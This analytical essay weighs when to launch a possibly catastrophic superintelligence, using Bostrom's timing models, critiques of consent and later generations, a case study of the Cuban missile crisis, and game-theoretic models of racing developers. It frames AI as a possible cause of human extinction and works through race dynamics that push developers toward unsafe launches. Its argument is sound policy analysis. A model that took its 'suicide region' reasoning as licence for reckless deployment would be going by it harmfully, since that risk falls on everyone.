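The 97% limit in the first row applies when waiting does not reduce the risk. If researchers could cut the risk by a tenth each year, even a person who cared only about their own life would refuse to launch if the risk were above 19%. Anyone who quotes 97% as the risk a selfish person should accept is therefore assuming that safety research would not reduce it.

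The longest waits in the table occur when progress is moderate. When progress is very slow, people would die waiting for little benefit, and when it is very fast, a short wait is enough. Discounting lengthens some waits considerably. For a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, a 3% discount rate changes the best choice from launching at once to waiting 29 years.

Bostrom thinks safety research will speed up once developers have a system that could be launched, because they can then test the actual system instead of guessing about it, and use it to help with the research. He assumes a burst of rapid progress lasting weeks or months, then about a year of fast progress, then slower gains as the easy problems run out. In his model, delay therefore reduces risk fastest just after the system is ready. Once the risk has fallen to 10%, another year of delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by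 about two more percentage points. For many starting risks, the best plan is to pause for a few months or years once the system is ready. In some scenarios the best plan, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", also includes hurrying to reach that point.

Bostrom assumes this burst of progress will happen but has no evidence for it yet. A developer would also need to be able to stop at that point, and rivals might make that difficult. Bostrom also models safety tests that dangerous systems usually fail, and finds it best to launch sooner after passes and later after failures. He adds that tests are useful only if decision-makers let the results change their plans.

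Economists have reached similar results with other models. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension*, added the option of pausing to Jones's model. In August 2025, after finding an error in the code, Houlden reported that pausing was best in some cases.

### Why a selfish person might take more risk than an altruist

Bostrom also cites a simpler model by Binder (2021), in which the only aim is humanity's survival. Other dangers, such as nuclear war or engineered diseases, could end humanity in any year, and a safe superintelligence would remove them. If those dangers have a yearly probability $h$, and the risk from launching the superintelligence falls at a rate $r$, the largest risk worth taking today is $h/(h+r)$.

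Suppose other dangers carry a combined extinction risk of 0.1% a year, and safety research cuts the risk from launching by a tenth each year. Someone who cares about humanity's survival would then accept at most a 1% risk from launching. Binder points out that a selfish person should use a higher figure for the yearly risk from other dangers, because a person is much more likely to die in any year than humanity is. For someone with 40 years left to live, that figure is 2.5%, and the limit rises to 20%. A government that feared a nuclear attack might also use a higher figure than humanity as a whole should.

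Both decision-makers would die in the catastrophe, but the selfish one accepts twenty times the risk because caution benefits a person who will eventually die anyway less than it benefits a species that may not die out. Someone who fears only for their own life can therefore be less careful than someone who also fears for everyone else's.

Binder also concludes that publishing a safety technique could increase the danger. A selfish developer would wait if the risk were 25%, but would launch if a technique cut it to 15%, which is still far too high for humanity. Without the technique, the developer would have launched a little over two years later, when the risk had fallen to 20%. Publishing the technique therefore does harm only if someone more careful would have taken control of the decision in the meantime.

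### How age changes the answer

The average of 40 years hides large differences by age. The table uses round, illustrative figures of 45 years left for a 35-year-old and 12 for a 75-year-old. The other values come from Bostrom's formulas.

| | Aged 35 | Aged 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Years left without the technology | 45 | 12 |
| Limit if success gives 1,400 years | 96.8% | 99.1% |
| Limit if success adds 20 years | 31% | 62.5% |
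| Wait if the risk is 50% and falls by a tenth a year | 10 years | 15 months |

If the choice is now or never and the prize is 1,400 years, age hardly matters, because both people have little to lose by comparison. Age matters much more if the prize is modest or if waiting helps. The last row also assumes the 1,400-year prize, and a 75-year-old could easily die during the ten years that a 35-year-old would prefer to wait. The formula assumes that a person's chance of dying is the same every year, but the real chance rises with age. Both people are therefore safer now than the formula implies, and should probably wait somewhat longer than the table shows.

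Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. He thinks giving extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of justice recommend, would make the best launch date earlier. He acknowledges that people's actual preferences may differ from these calculations, for example because some want the profit or glory of building the technology.

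### Children and later generations

A 75-year-old with a grandchild may accept less risk of extinction than one who considers only their own life. Suppose the grandparent has 12 years left, the grandchild has 70, and success adds 20 years to everyone's life. If the grandparent values a year of the grandchild's life at half a year of their own, holding back is worth $12 + 35 = 47$ years and success is worth $32 + 45 = 77$. The highest risk worth accepting falls from 62.5% to 39%. If success gave both of them 1,400 years, the limit would still be about 98%, because the grandchild would gain so much too.

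Bostrom expects concerns of this kind to roughly cancel out, because younger people also care about parents and grandparents who cannot wait. That may be true of affection among people now alive, but parents who will die anyway can take comfort that their children will outlive them. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economic study of how extinction risk affects people's patience, similarly argues that people who are not purely selfish can partly make up for their own deaths by having children, but cannot make up for extinction this way. The voting records of legislators with draft-age sons suggest that concern for one's children can change decisions, even when the danger to the child is small.

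Many people also want humanity to continue after everyone they know is dead. If someone values that as much as the rest of their own life, the highest extinction risk worth accepting falls from 44% to 28% at a 3% discount rate. If they value it five times as much, the limit falls to 12%. But if all 1,400 years count equally, valuing it five times as much lowers the limit only from 97% to 85%. A moderate concern for the future therefore defeats the argument for accepting a large risk only if one also doubts that distant centuries of one's own life are worth very much.

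The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects to leaving out later generations, especially since Bostrom's earlier work emphasized them so heavily. One of Jones's examples shows that counting them does not automatically lead to caution. If the same number of people are born each year and each lives twice as long, the world's population doubles. A planner who values all future lives equally would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction to double lifespans, if the only alternative were never doubling them.

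The option of waiting changes this result. Suppose humanity would otherwise last 10,000 years, and that by waiting a century it could double human lifespans without any risk. Waiting would lose half the value of one century out of a hundred, so the largest risk worth taking to avoid the delay would be 0.5%. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that very long delays can be best from the impersonal perspective if they make extinction less likely. His disagreement with Häggström is therefore largely about whose interests to count, and much less about the arithmetic.

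Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In a note on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he adds that the analysis from the impersonal perspective might never get done. He also says a pause could backfire by coming too early and discrediting later warnings, pushing the work into military programs or less cooperative countries, or turning into a permanent ban. Häggström thinks the disclaimer about policy lets Bostrom argue for speed while denying that he recommends it, and he worries that politicians and AI executives will treat the calculations as a guide to policy.

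Häggström also doubts that the calculations describe what people want. He expects that most ordinary people, if asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a thousand-year life, would reject the question as absurd, and that few would accept even 1%. He cites no survey, so this is a guess, but his own case supports it somewhat. He was 58 when he wrote, and in Bostrom's model people that age have more to gain from haste than the average adult, yet he called arguments for speeding up AI abhorrent in present circumstances.

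### Risking other people's lives

A heart patient who chooses surgery risks only his own life, and a surgeon who operates on someone who has refused commits a crime. Launching superintelligence imposes the risk on everyone, including people who would have refused it. Häggström criticizes Bostrom for saying nothing about consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before a launch.

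Bostrom notes that the probability of extinction in his model could equally stand for the expected fraction of the population that dies. If a launch were certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% an average of 1,400 more years, the average across everyone would be 42 years. That is more than the 40 they could expect without it, so the simple formula would count the launch as worthwhile. A person who did not know which group they would be in might accept those terms on the formula's assumptions, but hardly anyone would think it right to impose them on others.

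Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping a rising drawbridge, with a 1% chance of killing himself, the passenger and the two relatives in the back seat. A sane passenger would refuse, but the driver has at least asked. Sharing the danger does not give him the right to decide for the passengers.

Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's consent would be impractical. A patient can refuse treatment without stopping anyone else from having it, but if each person could veto a project that affects the whole world, almost no such projects would go ahead. Without a veto, some people would bear risks they had refused. He therefore asks for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He says no such elections have taken place.

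Consent to one launch would not be enough either, because voters would need to set a limit on the total risk. Aaronson's 2% figure was the risk he might accept for AI development as a whole, and Häggström warns against applying such a limit separately to each new model. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity's chance of surviving 35 releases would be slightly less than half.

Whether voters would set a lower limit on risk than current decision-makers depends partly on age. The median person in the world is a little over 30, and most heads of government are much older. By Bostrom's formulas, even an entirely selfish electorate would probably want to wait longer than entirely selfish leaders.

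## When either side can step back: the Cuban missile crisis

Bostrom's heart patient accepts a risk of death because success would give him many more years of life. In October 1962 John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev came close to a nuclear war that might well have killed them both, and neither could have gained anything comparable by winning it. Within two weeks each had made concessions to avoid it. The crisis is the best historical case for the view that people who share a danger take care to prevent it. But several other people faced much the same danger that month and wanted to act differently, so the crisis can also be used to test that view.

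### Thirteen days

During the summer of 1962 Khrushchev secretly shipped nuclear missiles to Cuba, whose leader, Fidel Castro, feared an American invasion. The year before, CIA-backed Cuban exiles had landed at the Bay of Pigs and failed to overthrow him. An American U-2 spy plane photographed one of the missile sites on 14 October, and President Kennedy heard about it on the 16th. He gathered a group of advisers, later known as the ExComm. In *Thirteen Days*, his brother Robert Kennedy (1969) recalled a general feeling at the start that an air strike could be the only course. On 20 October the president chose a naval blockade instead, and two days later he announced it on television and demanded that the Soviets remove the missiles.

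*MAD, not Marx* (Craig and Radchenko, 2018) uses Soviet archives to describe Khrushchev's side. He twice ordered his commander in Cuba, General Issa Pliev, not to use nuclear weapons without Moscow's permission. On 25 October he told the Presidium, the party's ruling committee, "The future depends not on Cuba but on our country." The next day he wrote to Kennedy, suggesting that the missiles would become unnecessary if the United States promised not to invade.

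The worst day was Saturday 27 October. A second letter from Khrushchev also demanded that the United States remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. A Soviet crew in Cuba shot down a U-2 and killed its pilot. That evening Kennedy answered the first letter, offering to end the blockade and promise not to invade Cuba if the Soviet weapons left under United Nations supervision. He also agreed to remove the Jupiters if Moscow kept that secret. Khrushchev accepted on Sunday and broadcast his reply by radio because he feared any delay might lead to war by accident.

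### What the leaders said about dying

Kennedy secretly recorded some of his meetings, so part of the evidence doesn't depend on anyone's memory. Naftali and Zelikow (2001) transcribed his 19 October meeting with the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, in *The Presidential Recordings*. General Curtis LeMay of the air force told Kennedy, "You're in a pretty bad fix." Kennedy replied, "You're in there with me," and then, after some forced laughter, "Personally." Later in the meeting he said that Soviet missiles aimed at cities might kill 80 or 100 million people, which meant "the destruction of a country".

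The usually quoted odds of war come from Kennedy's speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, who reported in a 1965 biography that the president had put them at between one in three and even. The Harvard Gazette (2007) gives the same range as the judgment of historians in hindsight. If the odds were one in three and war would have killed about half of the 186 million Americans, an average American had roughly a one-in-six chance of being killed, and someone in Washington had a higher one. Compton's three in a million was too small to worry a selfish person, but this risk gave even a president who cared only about his own life good reason to avoid war.

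Some officials and their families had a chance to get away. Admiral George Anderson told Kennedy on tape that the navy would take families off its base at Guantánamo Bay in Cuba just before an air strike, and they left on 22 October, the day of the president's speech. The government had a bunker in the Virginia hills for senior officials. In a 1964 interview, Jacqueline Kennedy recalled asking her husband not to send her and the children away, because she would rather die with him. Sorensen, who helped draft the reply to Khrushchev, told an audience decades later that "we thought Saturday would be the last day on earth", according to The Daily Princetonian's *JFK speechwriter recalls Cuba crisis* (2006).

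In his letter of 26 October (*Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy*, 1962), Khrushchev appealed directly to the danger he and Kennedy shared. He wrote that only "lunatics or suicides" would attack the United States knowing it would retaliate, and added, "We, however, want to live". He said he had been in two wars, and that neither leader could stop a war once it began. But he was trying to persuade Kennedy that the missiles were not a threat, so he had reason to write this whether or not he was afraid. He spoke in similar terms that day in a private talk with an Iranian diplomat, asking how anyone could say goodnight while "sleeping on a powder keg".

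Khrushchev was franker several months after the crisis, in a conversation that Norman Cousins recalled in *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (1977). He said he had asked his military advisers whether holding firm would kill five hundred million people, and they looked at him as though he were mad or a traitor. He asked Cousins what good it would have done him "in the last hour of my life" to know that the Soviet Union's honor was intact while both countries lay in ruins. Cousins published this account fifteen years after the crisis, and Khrushchev, whom the Chinese were calling a coward, had reason to present his retreat as good sense.

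### Kennedy and the Joint Chiefs

LeMay would have been in as much danger as Kennedy, but he and the other Chiefs unanimously recommended a massive air strike without warning. They disagreed only about whether to invade as well. They didn't think they were asking the president to take a bigger risk. General Earle Wheeler of the army called a strike followed by a blockade and an invasion the "lowest-risk course of action" for protecting Americans. LeMay said that a blockade would "lead right into war" and compared it to appeasing Hitler at Munich. He expected the Soviet Union to back down, as he thought it had when American marines landed in Lebanon in 1958.

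Kennedy expected the opposite and told the Chiefs that Khrushchev could not let the Americans kill a lot of Russians and do nothing. He thought the Soviets would probably seize West Berlin, which the Western powers could not defend with conventional forces, and that his only alternative then would be to fire nuclear weapons.

The break-even formula has to change here, because every option carried some risk of war. Suppose LeMay and Kennedy both value removing the missiles peacefully at 100 and nuclear war at 0. Suppose also that LeMay puts the risk of war at 5% for a strike and 20% for a blockade, while Kennedy puts it at 30% and 10%. LeMay then rates a strike at 95 and a blockade at 80, and Kennedy rates a strike at 70 and a blockade at 90. Dreading war more would only have strengthened each man's preference for his own plan. If nuclear war is worth −300 to both, LeMay's preference for a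 strike grows from 15 points to 60, and Kennedy's for a blockade grows from 20 to 80.

So the president and his generals may have been equally afraid and still disagreed about what to do, because they expected different reactions from the Soviet Union. Kennedy also had his own reasons to doubt the Chiefs. In an interview transcript published by the National Security Archive, Sorensen said the failure at the Bay of Pigs showed Kennedy that intelligence and military officers could be wrong, and that this "altered his whole approach toward government." A few weeks before the missile crisis, when troops were slow to reach a riot at the University of Mississippi, Kennedy was taped complaining that the military's promises of split-second timing never worked out.

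Robert Kennedy remembered one of the Chiefs arguing that the United States could use nuclear weapons because its enemies would use theirs. He reflected that if such military advice turned out to be wrong, "no one would be around at the end to know". The risk of disgrace after losing an ordinary war gives a general a reason to check his advice. After a nuclear war there might have been nobody left to disgrace him, so he still feared death but was under less pressure to be right.

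The president's advisers changed their minds although their exposure had not changed. On the evening of his speech, Kennedy met congressional leaders, several of whom called the blockade too weak and wanted an attack. He was upset, but later told his brother Robert that the ExComm had first reacted in much the same way. Unlike the congressmen, the ExComm had spent most of a week arguing about it. On 21 October, the general who would have commanded the air strike also told Kennedy that even a major attack was not certain to destroy all the missiles. Robert Kennedy said the strongest argument against a surprise attack was that it would ruin America's moral standing.

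### Khrushchev and Castro

On the night of 26 October, Castro warned Khrushchev to expect an American attack within 24 to 72 hours (*Fidel Castro's Letter*). He thought an air strike was most likely and a full invasion less likely but possible. If the Americans invaded, he wrote, the Soviet Union should never let them strike first with nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *Castro Urged Soviet Nuclear Attack in ’62* translates the next part as saying that an invasion would be "the moment to forever eliminate such a danger", however hard and terrible that solution would be.

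People have read the letter in different ways. Khrushchev took it as a proposal to strike first and asked whether it showed "temporary madness or the absence of brains". When Cuba published the text in 1990, a Deseret News report, *Letter Shows Castro Opposed Pre-emptive Strike Against U.S*, presented it as evidence against the claim that Castro had wanted an immediate attack. An archivist's summary attached to the Soviet copy, *Telegram from Fidel Castro to N. S. Khrushchev* (1962), says he seems to suggest a retaliatory strike. The letter does make the strike depend on an invasion, but "retaliatory" is generous, since the Soviet Union would have been answering conventional troops with nuclear weapons and might have been the first to use them.

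Castro could not have expected to survive this. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, recalled that Castro told him in 1992 he had known Cuba would be totally destroyed. In taped memoirs that Time published as *Khrushchev's Secret Tapes*, Khrushchev recalled telling Castro that Cuba would have been "crushed into powder". Khrushchev said Castro denied having suggested a strike.

The view that personal danger makes leaders gamble explains the difference between Khrushchev and Castro fairly well. Khrushchev could withdraw his missiles and stay in power. Castro expected the Americans to invade whatever he did, and an invasion would very probably have ended his government and his life, so he had little to gain by holding back. He said at a conference in Havana in 1992 that he "could not conceive of any retreat", according to *Fidel Castro—Nikita Khrushchev Messages During the Cuban Missile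 Crisis of 1962* on the blog dwkcommentaries.

Khrushchev had a different explanation. He told the Czechoslovak leader that Castro had no idea what thermonuclear war was, or that revolutionary passion had blinded him to it. Khrushchev had been reading his own scientists' reports on the subject for eight years. The two leaders differed both in what they knew and in what they could save by retreating, so we can't tell from comparing them which difference mattered more.

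### Savitsky and Arkhipov

Two officers on the Soviet submarine B-59 shared their danger even more equally. On 27 October, American warships hunted the submarine near the blockade line and dropped small explosive charges to make it surface. It carried one nuclear torpedo. The National Security Archive describes extreme heat and failing equipment on board.

Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, gave the best-known account, which appears in Mozgovoi (2002), *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots*. He remembered the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordering the crew to assemble the nuclear torpedo and shouting, "We will die but we will sink them all". Savitsky then controlled his anger, consulted Vasily Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine brigade, and the deputy political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface. The Archive calls the part about the torpedo controversial.

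In a 1997 talk, Arkhipov said the danger came after the submarine had surfaced. He described aircraft passing 20 to 30 meters overhead, more than 300 cannon shells, and searchlights that blinded the men on the bridge. He said the commander could have instinctively ordered an emergency dive, and once underwater nobody would have asked whether the planes had been shooting at the submarine or around it. The Archive notes that Arkhipov played down both his own role and how close Savitsky came to firing.

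Two other officers, Viktor Mikhailov and Anatoly Leonenko, also left accounts. Peace News compared their accounts with Orlov's and concluded that all three men describe Savitsky ordering his crew to prepare the torpedo and then changing his mind. It adds that Arkhipov probably helped persuade him. According to the blogger Tara Ross, the historian Serhii Plokhy used the same two accounts to argue that the submarine surfaced because its batteries were running low. In this version, an American plane was dropping flares to light the area for photographs, and the officers mistook them for tracer bullets.

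No one can now establish how close Savitsky came to firing. If Orlov's memory is even roughly right, Savitsky had already accepted that he would die, so fear of death could do little to restrain him. He may also have thought that a war had started above him and that surfacing would not make him safe. Arkhipov, who would have died with him, apparently stayed calmer. Robert Kennedy saw people differ in the same way in the White House, where the pressure brought out strengths in some men and overwhelmed others.

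### Could something else explain the caution?

Like the accidents at Los Alamos and Baikonur, these cases show that exposure does not make everyone careful, but they include no similar leader who was out of danger for comparison. The closest substitute is to compare the Soviet leadership at different dates. Under Stalin, Soviet doctrine held that war with the capitalist powers was inevitable and would end capitalism. In March 1954 the prime minister, Georgii Malenkov, said that nuclear war could destroy world civilization. His rivals, including Khrushchev, used the remark to help remove him. Delegates to a party meeting in January 1955 roared with laughter as the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, mocked the remark.

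That November the Soviet Union tested its first true hydrogen bomb. Two months later Kliment Voroshilov, the head of the Supreme Soviet, told his colleagues "We'll all die" if such weapons were used, and Khrushchev did not contradict him. In February 1956 Khrushchev committed the party to peaceful coexistence with the West. He later recalled that he could not sleep for several days after a 1954 report from the physicist Igor Kurchatov. Craig and Radchenko's account suggests that Soviet leaders changed their view of what was acceptable because they learned they would share the destruction. But the new bomb could also deter an attack, which gave them another reason to stop planning for war.

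Even if danger restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev, it may not have been danger to themselves. The same warheads threatened them and their countries, and most of what they said that October concerned their countries. Kennedy spoke to the Chiefs of dead cities and made one wry remark about sharing the risk. Khrushchev wrote that Communists value their own lives but value the lives of the peoples more. A president in a bunker might have survived a war that killed half of his fellow citizens, and nothing on the tape suggests that this would have reassured Kennedy. A leader threatened with thermonuclear attack has reason to fear for both himself and his country, and his words and choices don't show how much each fear restrains him.

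Political fears mostly worked against restraint. According to Nebraska Newspapers (1999), Sorensen thought Kennedy would have suffered severe political damage abroad if he had not responded. LeMay warned Kennedy that many Americans would see a blockade as weak. The people around Khrushchev worried about what the Chinese and the Albanians would say. Neither leader retreated to save his career, although Kennedy insisted on keeping the deal over Turkey secret.

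Many people attribute Kennedy's and Khrushchev's caution to their experience of war. The Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Recalling the Cuban missile crisis* (2018) quotes Sorensen as saying that Kennedy "knew war, and did not want war". But LeMay, who had led bombers over Germany, and General David Shoup of the marines, who had won the Medal of Honor on Tarawa in 1943, both recommended a strike. Shoup did ask why the missiles in Cuba were intolerable when those in Russia could already reach American cities. Khrushchev's son Sergei recalled in American Heritage's *Cold War Through Looking Glass* that after living through German bombing, young Russians "were not frightened by the atomic bomb". People on every side of these arguments had experienced war, which is consistent with Horowitz and Stam's finding that combat veterans were no more peaceful than civilians.

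### Why they took the risk to begin with

A nuclear war would have been as deadly to Khrushchev in May 1962, when he decided to send the missiles, as in October. He wanted to protect Cuba, to make up for having far fewer long-range missiles than the Americans, and to give them "a little of their own medicine" for the bases near Soviet borders. He also thought the plan would work. His security officials had assured him that palm trees would hide the missiles until he was ready to announce them.

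He seems to have relied on Kennedy's fear as well. In Time's *Breaking with Moscow*, the Soviet diplomat Arkady Shevchenko, who later defected, wrote that Khrushchev thought Kennedy would accept almost anything to avoid nuclear war. If so, Kennedy's exposure encouraged Khrushchev to take the risk. A provocation looks safer than it is to a leader who expects his opponent to give way for fear of dying. Craig and Radchenko describe a similar pattern over Berlin, where Khrushchev tried to scare the Americans but became frightened himself.

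Kennedy's part is harder to explain by overconfidence, since he knew that the blockade might lead to war. He said on tape that the missiles did not add much to the danger and that the main argument for acting was their political effect. McNamara also argued at first that they did not much change the military balance. Kennedy demanded their removal publicly, which meant that Khrushchev would lose prestige by agreeing. Kennedy understood this danger, according to *The Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962*, a study of his strategy. The journalist Richard Walton concluded in *The Cuban Missile Crisis* that Kennedy had gone to the brink of nuclear war irresponsibly and needlessly.

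Walton's charge can be put on the scale used earlier for the break-even risk. With success at 100, the decision-maker's own death at 0 and everyone's death at −300, a one-in-three risk is worth taking only if the alternative is worth −33 or less. To justify that risk, leaving the missiles in Cuba would have to be worse than the decision-maker's own death. Kennedy may have put the odds lower when he ordered the blockade than he did afterward. He also told the Chiefs that doing nothing would bring a confrontation over Berlin within a few months, which could also lead to nuclear war. If he was right, he had no safe alternative. He never tested whether quiet diplomacy, including a trade of the Turkish missiles, would have worked without a blockade.

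### Prudence or luck

For about twenty-five years, most American writers treated the crisis as Kennedy's finest hour, the historian Barton Bernstein writes in an article for the Arms Control Association. Later work has given Khrushchev more of the credit. Michael Dobbs, who wrote a history of the crisis, said in a radio interview that toward the end Kennedy and Khrushchev were "pretty much on the same side" (Connecticut Public, *On The Brink*, 2008). Craig and Radchenko go further and see a general pattern in which leaders bluster and start crises but find a way out once nuclear war looks possible.

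McNamara said in the 2003 documentary *The Fog of War* that luck had prevented nuclear war. Much of what happened on 27 October was outside either leader's control. Khrushchev had not ordered the attack on the U-2. Another U-2 strayed over the Soviet Union by mistake. The Soviet forces in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons that the Americans did not know about, and the Harvard Gazette reports that their commanders could fire them without further orders. The cables that Craig and Radchenko cite forbade this, but we cannot know whether officers would have obeyed if the Americans had invaded. Arkhipov and Savitsky could not contact Moscow at the critical moment.

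Prudence still mattered. The ExComm had agreed that if the Soviets shot down a U-2, American planes would destroy a missile site in return, subject to the president's permission, but Kennedy held back the attack. The peaceful outcome is still weak evidence that his and Khrushchev's caution made the crisis safe. If someone thinks it equally likely that the crisis carried a one-in-three chance of war or a one-in-a-hundred chance, learning that no war followed should lower their belief in the higher figure only from 50% to 40%. The whole series of Cold War crises that ended without war gives Craig and Radchenko a stronger case, but that evidence is subject to survivorship bias, since few historians might have survived to record a crisis that ended in war.

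### A danger they could reduce themselves

In May, when war was one remote possibility among many, Khrushchev's own exposure did not stop him from deciding to send missiles to Cuba. In October, war might have been only hours away. He was as vulnerable to a war as before, but its probability was now hard to underestimate, and whatever he did next would have an effect while he was still alive.

Each leader could also lower the danger without waiting for the other to agree. Khrushchev could tell Pliev not to fire and order his crews to take the missiles apart. American planes photographed the first signs of dismantling on 29 October. Kennedy could hold back the invasion force and not attack the site that shot down the U-2. The Soviet Union removed its missiles and the United States did not invade, though neither side signed a treaty. A later American memorandum in the State Department records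 describes the understanding as "implicit" and "never formally buttoned down".

Each man could bear to retreat because the other made it easier. Kennedy's promise not to invade let Khrushchev say in public that he had saved Cuba, and Khrushchev protected Kennedy at home by keeping the deal over Turkey secret. An official who spoke with Khrushchev afterward told WGBH that Khrushchev knew the retreat had damaged him politically. His colleagues removed him from office two years later, and he lived in retirement until 1971.

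Stepping back also made both leaders safer. By withdrawing his missiles, Khrushchev removed the Americans' main reason to attack, and he still had enough weapons at home to make an attack on the Soviet Union dangerous. If either man had believed that the other would go ahead regardless, as someone in a race may believe of a rival, he might have expected to be in just as much danger after giving way.

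## When a rival may go ahead anyway: models of a race and an experiment

Kennedy and Khrushchev could each make himself safer by stepping back, but a developer in a race may not be able to. In a race, the first to finish gains much more than the rest, and taking care slows a competitor down. Suppose two developers are each about to launch a system that has a 20% chance of killing everyone, including both of them, and that only the first launch matters. If the system works, the winner gets a prize worth V and the loser gets nothing. In a catastrophe, each loses L. If one developer holds back, the other launches at once.

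The developer who launches can expect $0.8V - 0.2L$, while one who holds back can still expect $-0.2L$, because the rival's system is just as dangerous. The expected loss is the same either way, so launching is better by $0.8V$. Each developer will therefore launch for any prize, however small, no matter how much they fear dying.

The loss counts again if holding back makes the catastrophe less likely. Suppose the rival, no longer pressed by a close competitor, spends longer on testing and cuts the risk to 15%. Holding back is then worth $-0.15L$, and the developer launches only if

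$$0.8V > 0.05L$$

So a developer will hold back if they think death is more than sixteen times as bad as the prize is good. Repeating the calculation with other figures shows how quickly fear of death stops affecting the decision as holding back does less to reduce the risk.

| Risk if the developer holds back | The developer holds back if L is more than |
|---|---|
| 0% (the rival stops too) | 4 times V |
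| 10% | 8 times V |
| 15% | 16 times V |
| 19% | 80 times V |
| 20% (holding back changes nothing) | No loss is large enough |

### Teams that choose how careful to be

Developers can usually also decide how much care to take with their own system. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race in which every team makes that choice. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely, and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, the AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

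A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, $1-e$ if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. Armstrong and colleagues call $e$ "enmity". When $e$ is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when $e$ is 1, it minds a rival's success as much as a disaster.

They then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. The simplest case is one in which teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, so that each of n teams has a chance of $1/n$ of winning. If a team lowers its safety, s, by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by $ε/μ$, and winning instead of losing is worth $se$ to it. But it might have won anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the cost balance when $se/μ = 1/n$, so

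$$s = \frac{μ}{en}$$

or full safety if that comes to more than 1.

With five teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, every team chooses a safety of 0.4, and the risk of a disaster in which all five lose everything is 60%. If they had all chosen full safety, there would have been no risk, and each would still have had a one-in-five chance of winning. But any one of them could then have gained by cutting its safety a little, and the others would have had to follow.

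The next table uses their formulas, with μ at 2, to give the risk of disaster in all three of the cases they study.

| Teams and enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

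Lower enmity always reduces the risk, and adding teams usually increases it. When all teams' capabilities are public, the leading team sets its safety at its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, e, so it takes few precautions when its lead is narrow. Risk is always lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. Knowing one another's capabilities is sometimes riskier than each team knowing only its own, but it can be safer if enmity is low and skill counts for little.

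Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can also lower it. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. At an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and just over 1% with five. If μ is close to zero, skill hardly matters and teams take no precautions.

Personal exposure enters this model through enmity, e. With W for winning, B for a rival's safe success and D for disaster, e equals $(W-B)/(W-D)$, which is the break-even formula with the rival's success in place of holding back. A team that values the three at 100, 50 and 0 has an enmity of 0.5. If it comes to fear disaster more and values it at −300, its enmity falls to 0.125. With five teams that know everyone's capability, this change cuts the risk of disaster from 45% to 14%. Fear therefore reduces the risk in this model, because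 each team controls the danger of its own system and will bear it if it wins.

### Launching at an expected loss

Fear has no such effect in Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a model of two rivals racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the mental work people do. Tan has countries such as the United States and China in mind. Let π be the probability that the system is safe, I the cost of launching it, and S the share of the prize that goes to whoever comes second. The expected payoffs are

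$$\text{Launching first: } (1-S)πV - (1-π)L - I$$
$$\text{Coming second: } SπV - (1-π)L$$

In the model, a player launches as soon as launching first is better than coming second, which happens when V exceeds $I/((1-2S)π)$. L does not appear in that expression because the term for catastrophe is the same in both lines. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect".

A launch has a positive expected value only if V exceeds $(I+(1-π)L)/((1-S)π)$. When V is below this threshold but high enough that launching is better than coming second, players are in what Tan calls the "suicide region", where they launch although they expect to lose by it.

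Suppose launching costs 10, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, a catastrophe costs each player 1,000 and the loser gets nothing. The players launch once the prize is worth 12.5, but launching is better than nobody launching only if the prize is worth more than 262.5. If the prize is 100, launching is worth −130 and coming second is worth −200, so both players rush to launch even though both would be better off if nobody did.

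If the loss from a catastrophe were 2,000 instead, the upper threshold would rise to 512.5 and the lower one would stay at 12.5. Tan correctly concludes that a worse catastrophe widens the suicide region, but this doesn't mean that more players launch. They behave exactly as before, and more of their launches count as bad bets.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A government that doesn't strike first survives as long as its enemy doesn't strike either, so the more destructive a war would be, the larger the prize needed to make a first strike attractive. In the AGI race, on Tan's assumptions, a player who waits faces the same danger because the rival launches anyway.

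Fear of catastrophe can even speed up a launch if each player thinks its own system is safer. Suppose a developer thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has 70%. Letting the rival launch first then adds 10 percentage points to the risk of losing 1,000, an expected loss of 100. Since launching costs only 10, the developer would launch even if the prize were worthless, and greater fear of catastrophe would make it more eager to do so. Two rivals can each believe their own system is safer, though at least one of them must be wrong. Stockton Rush had far more faith in his submersible than outsiders did, and a developer with that much faith in its own methods would see launching first as the cautious choice.

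Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", a serious accident short of extinction, would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs. This follows from the model if the accident only persuades people that L is larger. But an accident could also persuade each side that the other is now frightened enough to stop, a possibility the model excludes because it treats the rival's launch as given.

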